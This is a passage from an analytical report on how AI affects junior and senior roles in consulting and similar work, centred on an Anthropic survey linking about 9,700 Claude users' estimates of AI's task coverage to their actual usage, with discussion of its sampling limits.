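Armstrong's argument is still good, but it applies more to partners than to analysts. The hypothetical consultant from the section on judgements spends a quarter of the week on interviews and presentations, while the junior colleague who does research instead of interviews spends only a tenth. 第一财经 describes junior consultants' traditional work as research, data analysis and slides, and says AI can now do it. A firm could agree with Armstrong about persuasion and still decide that each partner needs two analysts instead of four.

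### What staff think AI can do

Surveys of workers avoid some of the firms' incentives but have their own problems. In April 2026, Anthropic launched the largest recent survey that links opinions to actual use, and it published the first results in June. Anthropic asked a random sample of Claude users what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own, and what share it would be able to do in 12 months. It then linked the answers of about 9,700 people to samples of their Claude sessions.

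People's estimates of how much of their work AI could do were higher than Anthropic's observed exposure scores and lower than the theoretical scores. Anthropic suggests that the estimates exceeded observed exposure because not everybody does every task in an occupation, and because the survey was more likely to reach people who use AI a lot. For example, suppose market research has ten equally long tasks and people use Claude for four of them. A market researcher who does only those four and one other would say 80%, while the occupation's coverage is at most 40%. People can also believe that AI could do a task they have never given it.

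Close to six in ten respondents expected the share to rise over the next year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then. People in highly exposed occupations expected about the same increase as everyone else.

People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of work that AI can do now about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year did. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never manage, the most common answers were about judgement and context, and the most experienced people were especially likely to mention trust and managing others. This fits the division of work between analysts and partners, although experienced people may also be more inclined to think they are irreplaceable.

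Respondents worried more about their juniors than about themselves. Only 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year, and 38% of those gave AI as the reason, or about 4% of everyone surveyed. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had a greater than 60% chance of losing their job. Those estimates are hard to take literally, because the payroll records show firms hiring fewer young people, not dismissing them at that rate.

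Anthropic's survey sample is far from typical. More than half of respondents work in computing or management, only 12% are women, and Anthropic left out people who rarely use Claude. It also combined occupations with few respondents to protect their privacy, so the survey is of little use for ranking consultants against financial analysts. Most respondents said AI had made them faster (86%) and improved the quality of their work (69%). These are their own estimates, and the managers who planned restaurant startups with agents became more confident without producing better plans.

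The independent surveys that Henseke and colleagues analysed in Britain and Bick and colleagues ran in the United States are more representative. They asked people about their use of AI, so researchers can use them to check Anthropic's usage records, but not its respondents' opinions about how much of their work AI could do alone.
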